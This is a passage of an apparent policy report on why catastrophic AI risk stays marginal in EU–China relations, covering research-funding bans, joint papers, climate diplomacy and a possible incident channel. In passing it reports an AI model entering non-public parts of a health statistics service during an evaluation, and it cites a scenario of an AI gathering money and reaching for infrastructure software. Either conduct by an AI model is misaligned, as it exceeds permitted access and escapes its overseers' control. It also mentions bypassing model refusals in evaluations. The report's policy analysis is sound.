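The flagship projects may go no further than technology that works in a laboratory. Chinese partners bring their own funding and are not automatically eligible for EU money. Joint projects can still use AI as a tool. For example, a project on crop disease could train software to recognise sick plants.

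### How the EU closed its AI projects to China

On 3 October 2023, two weeks after Věra Jourová's talks in Beijing, the Commission published a list of ten critical technology areas. It asked member states to begin by assessing the risks in four of them by the end of the year: AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology. As MERICS's *AI entanglements* explains, the fear was that technology would leak to foreign militaries or human rights abusers. The list did not name China or ban any cooperation.

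In May 2024 the Council of the EU adopted a recommendation on research security. It advises universities and research funders to check who a foreign partner is and how that partner might use the results. The recommendation is not binding and does not single out any country, so a professor in Delft may still write an AI paper with a colleague in Shanghai if the university accepts the risk.

Horizon Europe is stricter, because the Commission decides who may join the projects it pays for. By 2024 it had excluded China from innovation actions, which are projects close to the market, such as building prototypes. The rules for 2026 and 2027 extend the exclusion to most research and innovation actions, which produce new knowledge or test an idea in the laboratory. For AI calls, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) applies the rule "Legal entities established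 in China are not eligible to participate" to both kinds of project.

The ban covers every role, so a Chinese institute cannot join as a subcontractor, or even as a partner that pays its own costs. A May 2026 version of the general annexes to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2026) sets out these rules, but allows exceptions "on a case-by-case basis for justified reasons".

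| Type of project | What it does | Can organisations in China take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation action | Builds or demonstrates products and prototypes | No, in any subject |
| Research and innovation action | Produces new knowledge or tests an idea | Not in AI; yes in listed subjects such as biodiversity, farming and democracy |
| Coordination and support action | Pays for networks, workshops or work on standards | The China rule does not cover these, but a call can set its own limits |

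The Commission gives two main reasons for the ban: the lack of progress on the roadmap and the "undesired transfer of IP to China", which it says Chinese laws and industrial policy encourage. The first reason fits product development better than early research, because the EU and China had already agreed on the conditions for research, at least on paper. But the ban also covers laboratory work on AI. The second reason is more convincing for AI, because companies can turn a new method into a product within months.

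Universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are banned from all EU-funded research projects, even those about biodiversity. The Commission's stated reason is China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. The same ministry helped to pay for Chinese participants in Horizon 2020, and it is still DG CONNECT's regular partner in the ICT Dialogue, where European officials can discuss AI with it.

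The funding call most relevant to catastrophic risk has even tighter limits on who can take part. For 2027 the Commission has budgeted €44 million to train a European frontier model and to study how to make such models safe. The safety work may cover models that falsely appear to follow their developers' aims, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and automated testing. Participants must come from the EU or a short list of other countries, which includes Britain, Canada and South Korea but not China or the United States. The stated aim is to avoid depending on foreign technology, so distrust of China cannot be the only motive.

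Another call is titled "International cooperation in AI", but its €3 million is for adapting AI to local needs in poorer countries, mainly in Africa.

*Key Changes in the Horizon Europe 2026–2027 Work Programme*, a guide for researchers at Hungary's Corvinus University, lists AI among the fields closed to China, along with semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology and health. It warns that EU-based organisations under Chinese control may also be ineligible for some sensitive calls.

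CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, compares the EU's measures to a wall that has been "slowly but steadily rising". It attributes them partly to China's growth as a scientific power, citing figures of $723 billion for Chinese spending on research and development and roughly $410 billion for Europe's. Those figures could support restricting cooperation, because a stronger China is a more dangerous competitor, or pursuing it, because Europe has more to learn from Chinese scientists.

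The next EU research programme, due to start in 2028, will probably be harder for Chinese partners to join. Euresearch (2026), which advises Swiss researchers on EU funding, reports that the negotiators broadly agree to drop the clause limiting the programme to civilian purposes and to give research security more weight. Once the programme can pay for work with military uses, the Commission will have more to protect. The member states and the European Parliament have yet to settle the final text and the budget.

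### AI papers with authors in Europe and China

The most detailed count of joint papers comes from MERICS. It found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and at least one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The yearly number more than doubled between 2017 and 2021. Joint papers rose from about 5% to about 10% of Europe's AI output, and from 6% to 8% of China's AI output in English.

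About 47% of the papers had a British partner, so the EU's share is much smaller than the headline number. Germany came next, with about 12%. The method classifies authors by institution, not nationality. MERICS assumes that many authors in Europe were Chinese citizens studying or working there. If so, some of these papers are evidence of migration more than of cooperation between two research systems.

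Science|Business' *Europe overtakes US as biggest artificial intelligence research partner with China* (2023) summarises a study by Reconnect China, an EU-funded project, which found that joint papers on AI, machine learning and big data grew more than tenfold from 2011 to 2022. Nine of the ten European universities that published most with China were British, and the tenth was Delft. Table.Media's *EU researchers are increasingly publishing on tech topics with China* (2024) reports that about 65% of the joint work on digital technology was in applied science. Applied research is closer to products, and so to the Commission's concerns.

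The trend since 2022 is less clear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, after which research networks began to split for political reasons. Their study covers the whole world, including the sharp break between China and the United States. In July 2025 China was still the strongest AI research partner of scientists in the EU, according to Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). The two findings are compatible if European ties with China have lasted better than American ones. Papers appear long after a project begins, so publication counts will not show the effect of the 2026 Horizon rules for some time.

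That effect may be modest, because most joint AI research probably never depended on EU money. About half of the papers in the MERICS collection disclosed their funders, and 80% of those had Chinese funding. Even if the Commission closes its own projects, European scientists can still work with Chinese colleagues who already have grants.

These numbers also give the security concern some basis. MERICS counted 16,386 papers, 44% of the total, with Chinese partners that the military controls or has close ties with. Many were on harmless subjects such as medicine, but others were not. In 2022 a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich published work with a Chinese military university on using machine learning to extract data from aerial or satellite images, a step towards automated targeting.

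### China's own limits

European researchers also face Chinese restrictions. China's data rules can require a laboratory to get clearance before sending its data abroad. At the 2024 steering committee, the EU asked how China would apply these rules to research.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers installing restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register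 in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Under the draft, a European scientist could still read a Chinese paper, download a public model and ask a Chinese chatbot questions. Running an unpublished Chinese model in a European laboratory might require a licence if the model used a listed technology. This matters for safety work because researchers can discover through an interface that a model gives dangerous advice, but they need the model itself to study its internal workings or find out what it would do without its safeguards.

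### Could safety research be an exception?

A team in Delft and a team at Tsinghua University might want to test whether a model with public weights would help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. They would recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how well each group plans the work. This project looks easy to justify, because both governments would want the answer and neither would have to hand over a secret model to get it.

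The experiment has several parts, and they differ in how much harm they could do in the wrong hands.

| Part of the evaluation | Danger in sharing it | What the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the trial, scoring and statistics | Very little | Joint publication |
| Practice tasks with a harmless microbe | Little | Joint publication |
| Ways to get past the model's refusals | Some, because attackers can use them | Usually legal to publish, after the university has checked the risk |
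| Model answers for work on a real pathogen | High | May need an EU export licence |
| Detailed results for an unreleased model | High | Needs the developer's consent, and in China possibly an export licence or data clearance |

The first two parts are ordinary science, covering questions such as how many volunteers a trial needs and how to tell a lucky guess from real skill. EU export law exempts basic scientific research and information that is already public. Researchers have also found ways to write test questions that reveal little sensitive information. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its partners published WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, after removing the most sensitive material.

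The lower rows are different because a good test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. The teams need to know the correct steps to score the volunteers' plans. If they then write that the model solved the step where most beginners fail, a terrorist who reads it learns which step to ask about.

The Delft and Tsinghua teams could do a useful part of the project today, provided neither needs Horizon money for it. An application to Horizon Europe for an AI research project would fail unless the Commission granted an exception. The frontier AI call would not help, because it separately restricts which countries are eligible. A coordination and support action might pay for workshops where the teams compare methods, but such grants are not meant to pay for the experiment. The complete ban does not apply to Tsinghua, because it is not one of the industry ministry's universities. But MERICS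 notes that Tsinghua does important military AI research, and many European security officials would object for that reason alone.

Supporters of an exemption can argue that safety knowledge is worth more when both sides have it. If a Chinese company released a model that helps people make weapons, Europeans would be in danger too, and better Chinese testing makes such a release less likely. Joint trials would also show whether a European and a Chinese laboratory get the same result from the same model. Until they do, neither government has much reason to trust the other's tests. MERICS, writing about AI in general, notes that Chinese scientists can read European papers anyway, so a broad ban on cooperation keeps less from them than it seems to.

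Opponents can reply that people learn much more by working together than by reading, and MERICS accepts that the research process can pass on important knowledge. Safety work is also hard to separate from other AI research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer in a hospital and more useful to an army. If labelling a project "safety" gained it entry to an otherwise closed programme, applicants would soon use the label for all sorts of projects. The Commission's own €44 million call combined safety research with the training of a new frontier model, so it could not admit Chinese partners to the safety research alone without splitting the project.

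There is also a bargaining argument against an exemption, which is that it would give China something while the roadmap is still blocked. This is the weakest objection, because the blocked points are about patents, standards and public contracts, and China is unlikely to open its procurement market in return for a place in a study of virology advice.

The United States faced a similar choice in December 2024, when it renewed its science agreement with China for five years but limited it to basic research, according to *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). The new text excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. Testing an existing model is arguably not development, but officials would have to decide that case by case.

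A general exemption for "AI safety" would be too easy to abuse. A narrow one would be easier to justify. It would cover only public models and harmless practice tasks, exclude partners with military ties, and require both sides to check the work before publication. The Commission would not need a new law for this, since its rules already allow justified exceptions. The exemption would achieve less than supporters hope, because the safest parts of the work are already legal to share and the most dangerous parts would remain excluded. Its main benefit would be funding for joint trials, which scientists now have to fund some other way. Safety regulators would still need direct contacts to share results on unreleased models.

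## Why has catastrophic risk stayed at the margin?

The best explanation is that the EU and China have both preferred to deal with catastrophic AI risk in larger forums. The second-best is their disputes over trade and Ukraine, which took up much of the leaders' time and apparently led China to cancel the digital dialogue in June 2026. Distrust over human rights and military use, China's focus on the United States and the Commission's limited powers on security each explain less. Climate policy is a useful test of all five explanations, because the two sides had the same disputes in those years and still agreed a joint climate statement in July 2025.

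### How climate got its own channel

The EU and China set up a climate partnership at their summit in September 2005. According to the European Commission's *EU and China Partnership on Climate Change* (2005), they aimed by 2020 to demonstrate coal power with almost no emissions, by capturing the carbon dioxide and storing it underground, and to make important energy technologies much cheaper. They also listed six technical fields for joint work, including methane and hydrogen, and promised to review progress regularly, including at summits.

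In April 2010, four months after the Copenhagen climate conference ended without the binding treaty that Europeans wanted, the EU and China arranged more regular contact. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on Dialogue and Cooperation on Climate Change* (2010), climate commissioner Connie Hedegaard and Xie Zhenhua, a vice-chairman of China's planning agency, agreed to hold a regular dialogue. They also set up a "Climate Change Hotline" between themselves to share news quickly, and assigned senior officials and working-level staff to support the talks.

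The High-Level Environment and Climate Dialogue followed in September 2020, the same month the digital dialogue first met. The two are closely comparable because a Commission vice-president and a Chinese vice-premier lead each one. By June 2026 the EU and China were preparing the climate dialogue's seventh round, while the digital dialogue had met twice.

The climate dialogue also continued after the sanctions of March 2021. Six months later its co-chairs, Frans Timmermans and Han Zheng, agreed on a joint text, EEAS's *Joint Press Communiqué following the Second EU-China High Level Environment and Climate* (2021). They acknowledged that climate change and biodiversity loss pose an "existential challenge" to humankind, and cited the latest report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. They also agreed to meet at least once a year.

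### The climate statement of July 2025

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang led the Chinese side in the climate dialogue shortly before the 2025 summit. According to China's State Council, he wanted to "build greater consensus" with the EU. The leaders then adopted a short joint text with seven commitments, published in the European Commission's *Joint EU-China press statement on climate* (2025). The most precise commitment was to submit new national climate plans, running to 2035 and covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, before that November's UN conference in Brazil. The leaders also promised more cooperation on methane, carbon markets and clean technology.

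Weise and Mathiesen (2025), in *EU and China promise joint leadership on climate amid ‘turbulent’ geopolitics*, noted that the statement contained no concrete promises and did not name the leaders. Its deadline also added little, because the Paris Agreement already required every party to submit a new plan that year, as IISD explained. The EU and China could agree despite bad relations because they only had to repeat what they had already accepted in that treaty, where negotiators had settled the difficult questions ten years earlier.

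Regular meetings do not guarantee results either. Torney wrote in *Europe can do better* that the cooperation looked impressive "on paper" but should go deeper. By 2020, the target date of the 2005 partnership, the EU had no large coal power station that captured and stored its emissions.

### What AI lacks

| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that binds both sides | UN climate convention (1992), Paris Agreement (2015) | None |
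| Scientific body | IPCC, since 1988 | UN panel, created in August 2025 |
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None agreed |
| EU–China contacts | Regular talks between officials, ministers and a vice-premier | At most part of one item at the digital dialogue |
| Agreed bilateral aims | Several since 2005 | None |
| Next high-level meeting | Planned for 2026 | No date |

Wang Yi, a climate policy researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not the foreign minister), told the state news agency Xinhua in October 2026 that the Paris Agreement gave countries common goals, principles and a system for carrying them out. China has promised under the agreement to submit a climate plan, so an EU official can ask a Chinese counterpart about a missing one. The official has no similar promise to cite when asking how a Chinese company tests its AI models for biological risks.

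The meetings may be as much a result of political interest as a cause of it. The EU and China set up a climate dialogue because they already cared about climate. But the dialogue also had an effect. When a trade dispute blocked the joint climate text at the 2017 summit, climate officials were still in place to bring it back a year later. Neither side had officials with a mandate to raise extreme AI risks again after Věra Jourová spoke about them in 2023.

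Catastrophic AI risk also lacks advocates with a commercial interest in putting it on the agenda. Jens Eskelund, president of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, argued for cooperation in *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), published in the state-run Beijing Review. He fears that two separate sets of AI standards would raise costs for companies, and he wants compatible standards and data rules. A manufacturer can calculate those costs, but it has much less reason to lobby for tests of whether a chatbot can help design a pathogen.

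### Where the comparison with climate fails

The most obvious difference between AI and climate change is secrecy. A government can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and satellites can detect large methane leaks. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased AI model in this way, and may not know it exists. The developer has commercial reasons to hide how the model works, and a security agency may also want it kept secret if it is good at finding software flaws.

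The military value of AI adds to this problem. A country that reveals what its best model can do in a cyberattack may help a rival prepare a defence or copy the method. Explaining how it cut emissions from its steelworks would give up little military advantage. Climate policy also involves industrial secrets, such as battery designs, but negotiators can agree on emissions targets without discussing them.

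AI risk has no agreed unit of measurement, which may be the hardest difference from climate policy to overcome. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Duisburg or Tangshan, so the two sides can compare promises and add up results. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the computing used in training, and a smaller model could be more dangerous if its developers had trained it on virology. Two laboratories testing the same model can also get different results if one gives it better instructions or tools.

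Climate and AI also differ in timescale. Countries update their climate plans every five years, but a frontier model can fall behind within months. A plan agreed at one summit could therefore cover models that are no longer used by the next.

Finally, the EU and China have had far more time to work on climate. Thirteen years passed between the UN climate convention and their 2005 partnership. EU officials first publicly sought talks with China about extreme AI risks in 2023, so three years without a bilateral channel is not unusual by that standard. In their 2021 text, Timmermans and Han referred to recent natural disasters that had affected many thousands of people in China, the EU and elsewhere, whereas no AI disaster on that scale had given the two governments a similar reason to act.

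These differences make it unreasonable to expect an AI agreement as detailed as the climate ones. But they do not explain why AI risk is missing even from lists of common concerns, since two governments can name a danger without measuring it or revealing secrets.

### Trade and Ukraine

Chinese scholars often blame European trade policy for the poor state of dialogue. *Mixed signals emerge as China-EU contacts continue amid trade tensions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Jian Junbo of Fudan University, who warned that turning Europe's economic worries into "restrictive tools" could make cooperation more uncertain. In October, the same newspaper quoted Chinese experts who said that unilateral measures would undermine the spirit of dialogue (Chu and Yin, 2026, *China, EU ramp up engagement as trade chiefs meet in Beijing*). Europeans also see trade as an obstacle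 but blame Chinese subsidies and export controls. They also cite the war in Ukraine, which Ursula von der Leyen said in 2023 would define the relationship.

These disputes do not seem to have pushed out every other subject. China had withdrawn from the digital dialogue meeting planned for 23 June 2026 in Beijing, but on that day its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, was in Brussels for talks with Jessika Roswall, the EU's environment commissioner. The European Commission's *EU & China step up dialogue on biodiversity protection and finance* (2026) reports that they discussed plastic pollution, nature protection and the role of scientific panels such as the IPCC.

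Zhang Guoqing, who had led the Chinese side of the digital dialogue in 2023, was also still in contact with Europeans. Ma reports that Zhang addressed a video summit hosted by France in the week the cancellation became public, and called for economic cooperation and free trade.

Catastrophic risk was also missing from the advertised programme of a one-day conference that the EU's embassy in Beijing held on 12 May 2026. The conference had six thematic panels and plenty of time for subjects other than trade. The EU Delegation to China's *2nd EU-China Conference* lists skills, sustainability, standards, small firms and trust as subjects for the technology panel, and includes cybersecurity and non-proliferation among the global challenges for the security panel. A speaker may still have mentioned dangerous models.

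Trade and Ukraine explain why leaders had little time for AI in December 2023 and July 2025, and are the most likely reason for the cancellation in June 2026. They cannot explain why the joint statements of 2018 and 2019, which covered many other subjects, omitted AI.

### Distrust over human rights and military use

Gómez-Hernández and García García give the fullest European version of this argument. They write that AI could greatly expand surveillance and predictive policing in a society the state already watches closely. They also argue that China exports this model of government by selling "smart city" systems and public security tools along the Belt and Road. On this view, an EU official who discusses AI with China risks appearing to accept these uses. Many Chinese universities also have military connections, which is another reason for caution.

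Distrust as an explanation fits the events of 2021 to 2023 well. The sanctions over Xinjiang began the long break in relations, and Jourová later raised both human rights and extreme risks on the same visit. Distrust also helps explain why the EU closed its AI research projects to Chinese organisations.

Distrust is probably not the main reason catastrophic risk has stayed at the margin. If it were, the EU should have complained about Chinese AI at the July 2025 summit, but it did not mention AI at all. The European Council release from that day includes complaints about Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong alongside an agreement on climate, so the EU was able to criticise China and cooperate with it in the same document.

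Distrust can also be a reason to talk. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared what the other might do by mistake. Distrust is a stronger reason to avoid sharing test results or models, which the other side could put to military use, than to avoid agreeing that a danger exists.

### The Commission's limited mandate on security

This explanation is an inference from the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. No EU or Chinese official has publicly given it as the reason for the lack of talks. If it were right, national governments rather than the EU would handle security subjects with China.

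Some evidence supports the second part. In May 2024, China and France agreed a declaration on AI, promising to address its "potential and actual risks", according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), a state media report. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who helped draft the declaration, said the two sides agreed on safety and security "at a fundamental level" (Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*). The declaration suggests that China is willing to discuss AI risk with Europeans, but it does not show that Beijing would accept more specific wording on catastrophic harm.

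Kaja Kallas, who speaks for the EU on foreign and security policy, took part in the July 2025 summit meetings, where the EU raised cyberattacks from China and Chinese support for Russia's arms industry. The Commission also has its own powers over AI, since the AI Act has applied to makers of the most capable models since August 2025, including any Chinese company that offers one in Europe.

Climate policy shows that the EU can do a lot with incomplete powers. The EU treaties had no chapter on energy until 2009, and member states still choose their own energy sources, yet the 2005 climate partnership with China covered coal, power grids and energy efficiency. António Costa likewise named AI as a common problem despite limits on sharing intelligence.

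### Does Beijing care more about Washington?

The United States and China make the most capable AI models, so Beijing may see little reason to discuss their dangers with Brussels. Gómez-Hernández and García García point to Europe's weakness in frontier AI and to a growing division of the world into American and Chinese technology blocs. They think Europe would almost certainly stay on the American side if that division hardened. China would then have reason to doubt that the EU could keep to a separate agreement.

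Wang Yiwei, the former Chinese diplomat, gave Ng a different account of the EU's position. He said American tariffs and technology restrictions constantly pressured the EU to fall into line, but it did not want to be dragged into a confrontation with China. This gives Beijing a reason to court the EU. Offering to work together on AI would be an easy way to do so, and Xi Jinping may have intended his July 2025 offer that way.

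The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from late 2023, when Xi agreed to government talks on AI with President Biden but offered the EU nothing as specific. China has not publicly said that it considers the EU less important on frontier AI, so this motive remains a guess.

In climate diplomacy, by comparison, major breakthroughs have usually come from cooperation between the United States and China, according to newmobility.news' *EU and China pledge to step up efforts to combat climate change* (2025). The EU and China still built their own channel, and they kept using it after Washington turned away from climate diplomacy. Euronews' *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026) reported that they joined Canada in June 2026 at a climate meeting the United States did not attend. A focus on Washington could explain why China's offer was vague,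 but not why the EU left it unanswered.

### The preference for larger forums

Chinese officials have said openly that they want to discuss AI at the UN and in other large groups. The EU has also looked for global solutions, beginning with von der Leyen's 2023 proposal for an expert panel. Both have repeatedly joined other governments in signing general wording on AI safety, but have left it out of their bilateral texts.

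This happened most recently at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Zhang Guoqing, who had met Jourová 17 months earlier, attended as China's special envoy. China was one of more than 60 countries to sign a declaration calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, according to Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025). The EU also signed it. The wording was weaker than the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park in 2023, so large forums do not always produce stronger texts over time.

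The two sides have different reasons for this preference. China can count on support from many developing countries at the UN, and it can present American limits on chip exports as unfair to all of them. The EU hopes that other governments will copy the AI Act. Gómez-Hernández and García García therefore describe the EU–China rivalry as increasingly a contest over "venues and coalitions". The EU has built on the G7's work, while China has founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

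On climate, both sides prefer the UN just as strongly but also meet bilaterally. The first of seven commitments in their 2025 statement was to uphold the central role of the UN climate convention. In October 2026 Huang met Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for climate, during a UN conference in Armenia. He praised their bilateral dialogue as an important platform for advancing global talks as well, according to the state-run China Daily's *China and EU pledge climate cooperation* (2026). A preference for larger forums therefore explains where the EU and China discuss AI risk, but not why they do not prepare for those discussions together.

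### How much each explanation accounts for

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger forums | Shared wording on AI safety in 2019, 2023 and 2025, and none in bilateral texts | The lack of joint preparation, which is normal on climate |
| 2 | Trade and Ukraine | Little time for AI at the 2023 and 2025 summits; probably the June 2026 cancellation | The environment talks on 23 June 2026; the joint statements of 2018 and 2019 |
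| 3 | Distrust | Part of the break after 2021; the closure of EU research projects | Why the EU did not complain about AI in July 2025 |
| 4 | Washington first | A more specific Chinese agreement with the United States in 2023 | The EU's silence after Xi's offer |
| 5 | Limited mandate | Limits on what the Commission could share | Why the EU raised other security subjects |

The ranking is a matter of judgement because several explanations overlap. For example, distrust makes trade disputes worse, and a government that expects little from a bilateral meeting has more reason to go to the UN. The order of the third and fourth explanations is the least certain, since it depends on Chinese motives that officials have not made public.

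None of the five fully explains why Costa left AI off the list of global problems he brought to the July 2025 summit. Nearly all eight subjects on the list, from biodiversity to pandemics and debt, already had a treaty or an established international body, and officials whose job was to follow them. AI risk had much less of this support. The UN created its scientific panel on AI only the following month. The most likely reason is that nobody preparing the summit had the job of putting AI risk on the list.

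## Could the EU and China set up a channel on frontier AI risk?

The EU and China could set up a small channel on frontier AI risk using existing offices, but neither side appears to have proposed one. The simplest version would be a contact line between the EU's AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, so that officials could warn each other about a dangerous model. They would have to rely mostly on public information, because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential material with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. The United States and China agreed to create a similar line in September 2026, though they have not said publicly how it will work.

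### The US–China channel

President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest to an April announcement by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public.

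In New York on 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The Americans left chip export controls out of the proposal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

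The US and China announced an agreement at the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reports the dialogue and the channel.

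The two presidents agreed to this despite seeing the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to Euractiv's *China und die USA wollen nach dem Gipfeltreffen einen „Kommunikationskanal“ zum Thema KI eröffnen* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

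Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said the incident channel would let each alert the other directly, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report, or how the other side should respond to an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

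Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that their public positions on AI remained far apart. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel, and by early December there was no public sign that officials had used it. On the four levels of engagement, the United States and China have agreed wording on AI incidents but do not yet have a standing channel, because they have not named the offices that will run it.

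The Geneva talks between American and Chinese officials in May 2024 show why staffing matters. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of who staffed it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion also drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator took part only in supporting roles. China seemed to value the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks.

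### Does the EU still need its own?

One could argue that only a channel between the United States and China matters, because they make the most capable models. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, researchers at an American think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes part of this argument. It proposes starting with just the two countries because more members would make coordination harder and bring competing political aims, but it leaves room for others to join later.

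That is a good reason to keep the EU off the American line at first, but not a reason to reject a separate EU–China line, which would also have only two sides. The EU would have its own reasons to use it. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a Chinese company's model did the same to a Dutch data service, European officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and the US government might know no more than they did.

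The EU could also be the subject of a call between the United States and China. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes a scenario in which China learns that a leading AI laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is behaving strangely, gathering money on stock markets and trying to reach software linked to critical infrastructure. China then calls Washington. If that laboratory were in Paris, American and Chinese officials could be deciding what to do about a European company without any Europeans taking part.

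The American channel therefore makes an EU channel less necessary for military emergencies, which the Commission has no authority to handle. But it makes contact between regulators more useful, because the EU can restrict a model on its market and would want to know what the developer's own government knows. It also gives the EU a precedent to cite. China is evidently willing to discuss AI with a European government too, since Karson and Koh mention a China–UK dialogue co-chaired by Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Chinese foreign ministry.

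### What the EU could bring

The EU's main contribution would be a binding law and an office that enforces it. Under the AI Act, the maker of a systemic-risk model has four extra duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

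These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

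The AI Office carries out this work for the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model. Chinese testers would be meeting officials who are still building up their expertise. In 2025 the Commission looked for contractors, at a cost of about €9 million, to help test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

### What China could bring

China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework does not bind companies, but its list of dangers overlaps with the European one. The list includes AI systems that escape human control, the spread of knowledge about biological and other weapons, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and flaws that pass from an open-source model to the products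 that other companies build on it.

China's incident rules are stricter than the framework. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The rules cover chatbot companies as network operators, but they concern cyber incidents, whose seriousness is rated mainly by the harm in China. Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has singled out the loss of control over technology as a concern.

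For technical talks, China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. China presented the network in Paris in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members can test models and discuss methods, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

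| Danger | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The code of practice asks developers to assess whether people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model | The framework lists it and calls for people to keep final control |
| Biological weapons | The code asks developers to assess whether a model makes an attack much easier | The framework lists the spread of weapons knowledge; required checks before launch deal mainly with content |
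| Cyberattacks | The code covers help with large, sophisticated attacks; the Act also requires protection of the model itself | The framework lists the misuse of AI; binding rules require fast reports of cyber incidents |

The EU has gone further than China in turning concerns about dangerous models into duties for the companies that make them. A company can choose not to sign the code of practice, but it must then meet the duties in the Act in some other way. China requires faster reporting, giving companies hours to report a serious cyber incident, while the European code allows days.

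The EU and China are close enough on all three dangers to begin talks, and neither would have to persuade the other that the dangers exist. Cyber risk is probably the easiest to start with, because both already have emergency teams, reporting deadlines and a shared vocabulary for attacks, whereas no agreed way exists to measure loss of control. But cyber risk is also the subject on which each side suspects the other most.

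### A Chinese model that helps hackers

Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a new model on a website that Europeans use. Three weeks later, security researchers in Tallinn find that the model can break into a copy of a hospital's network with almost no human help.

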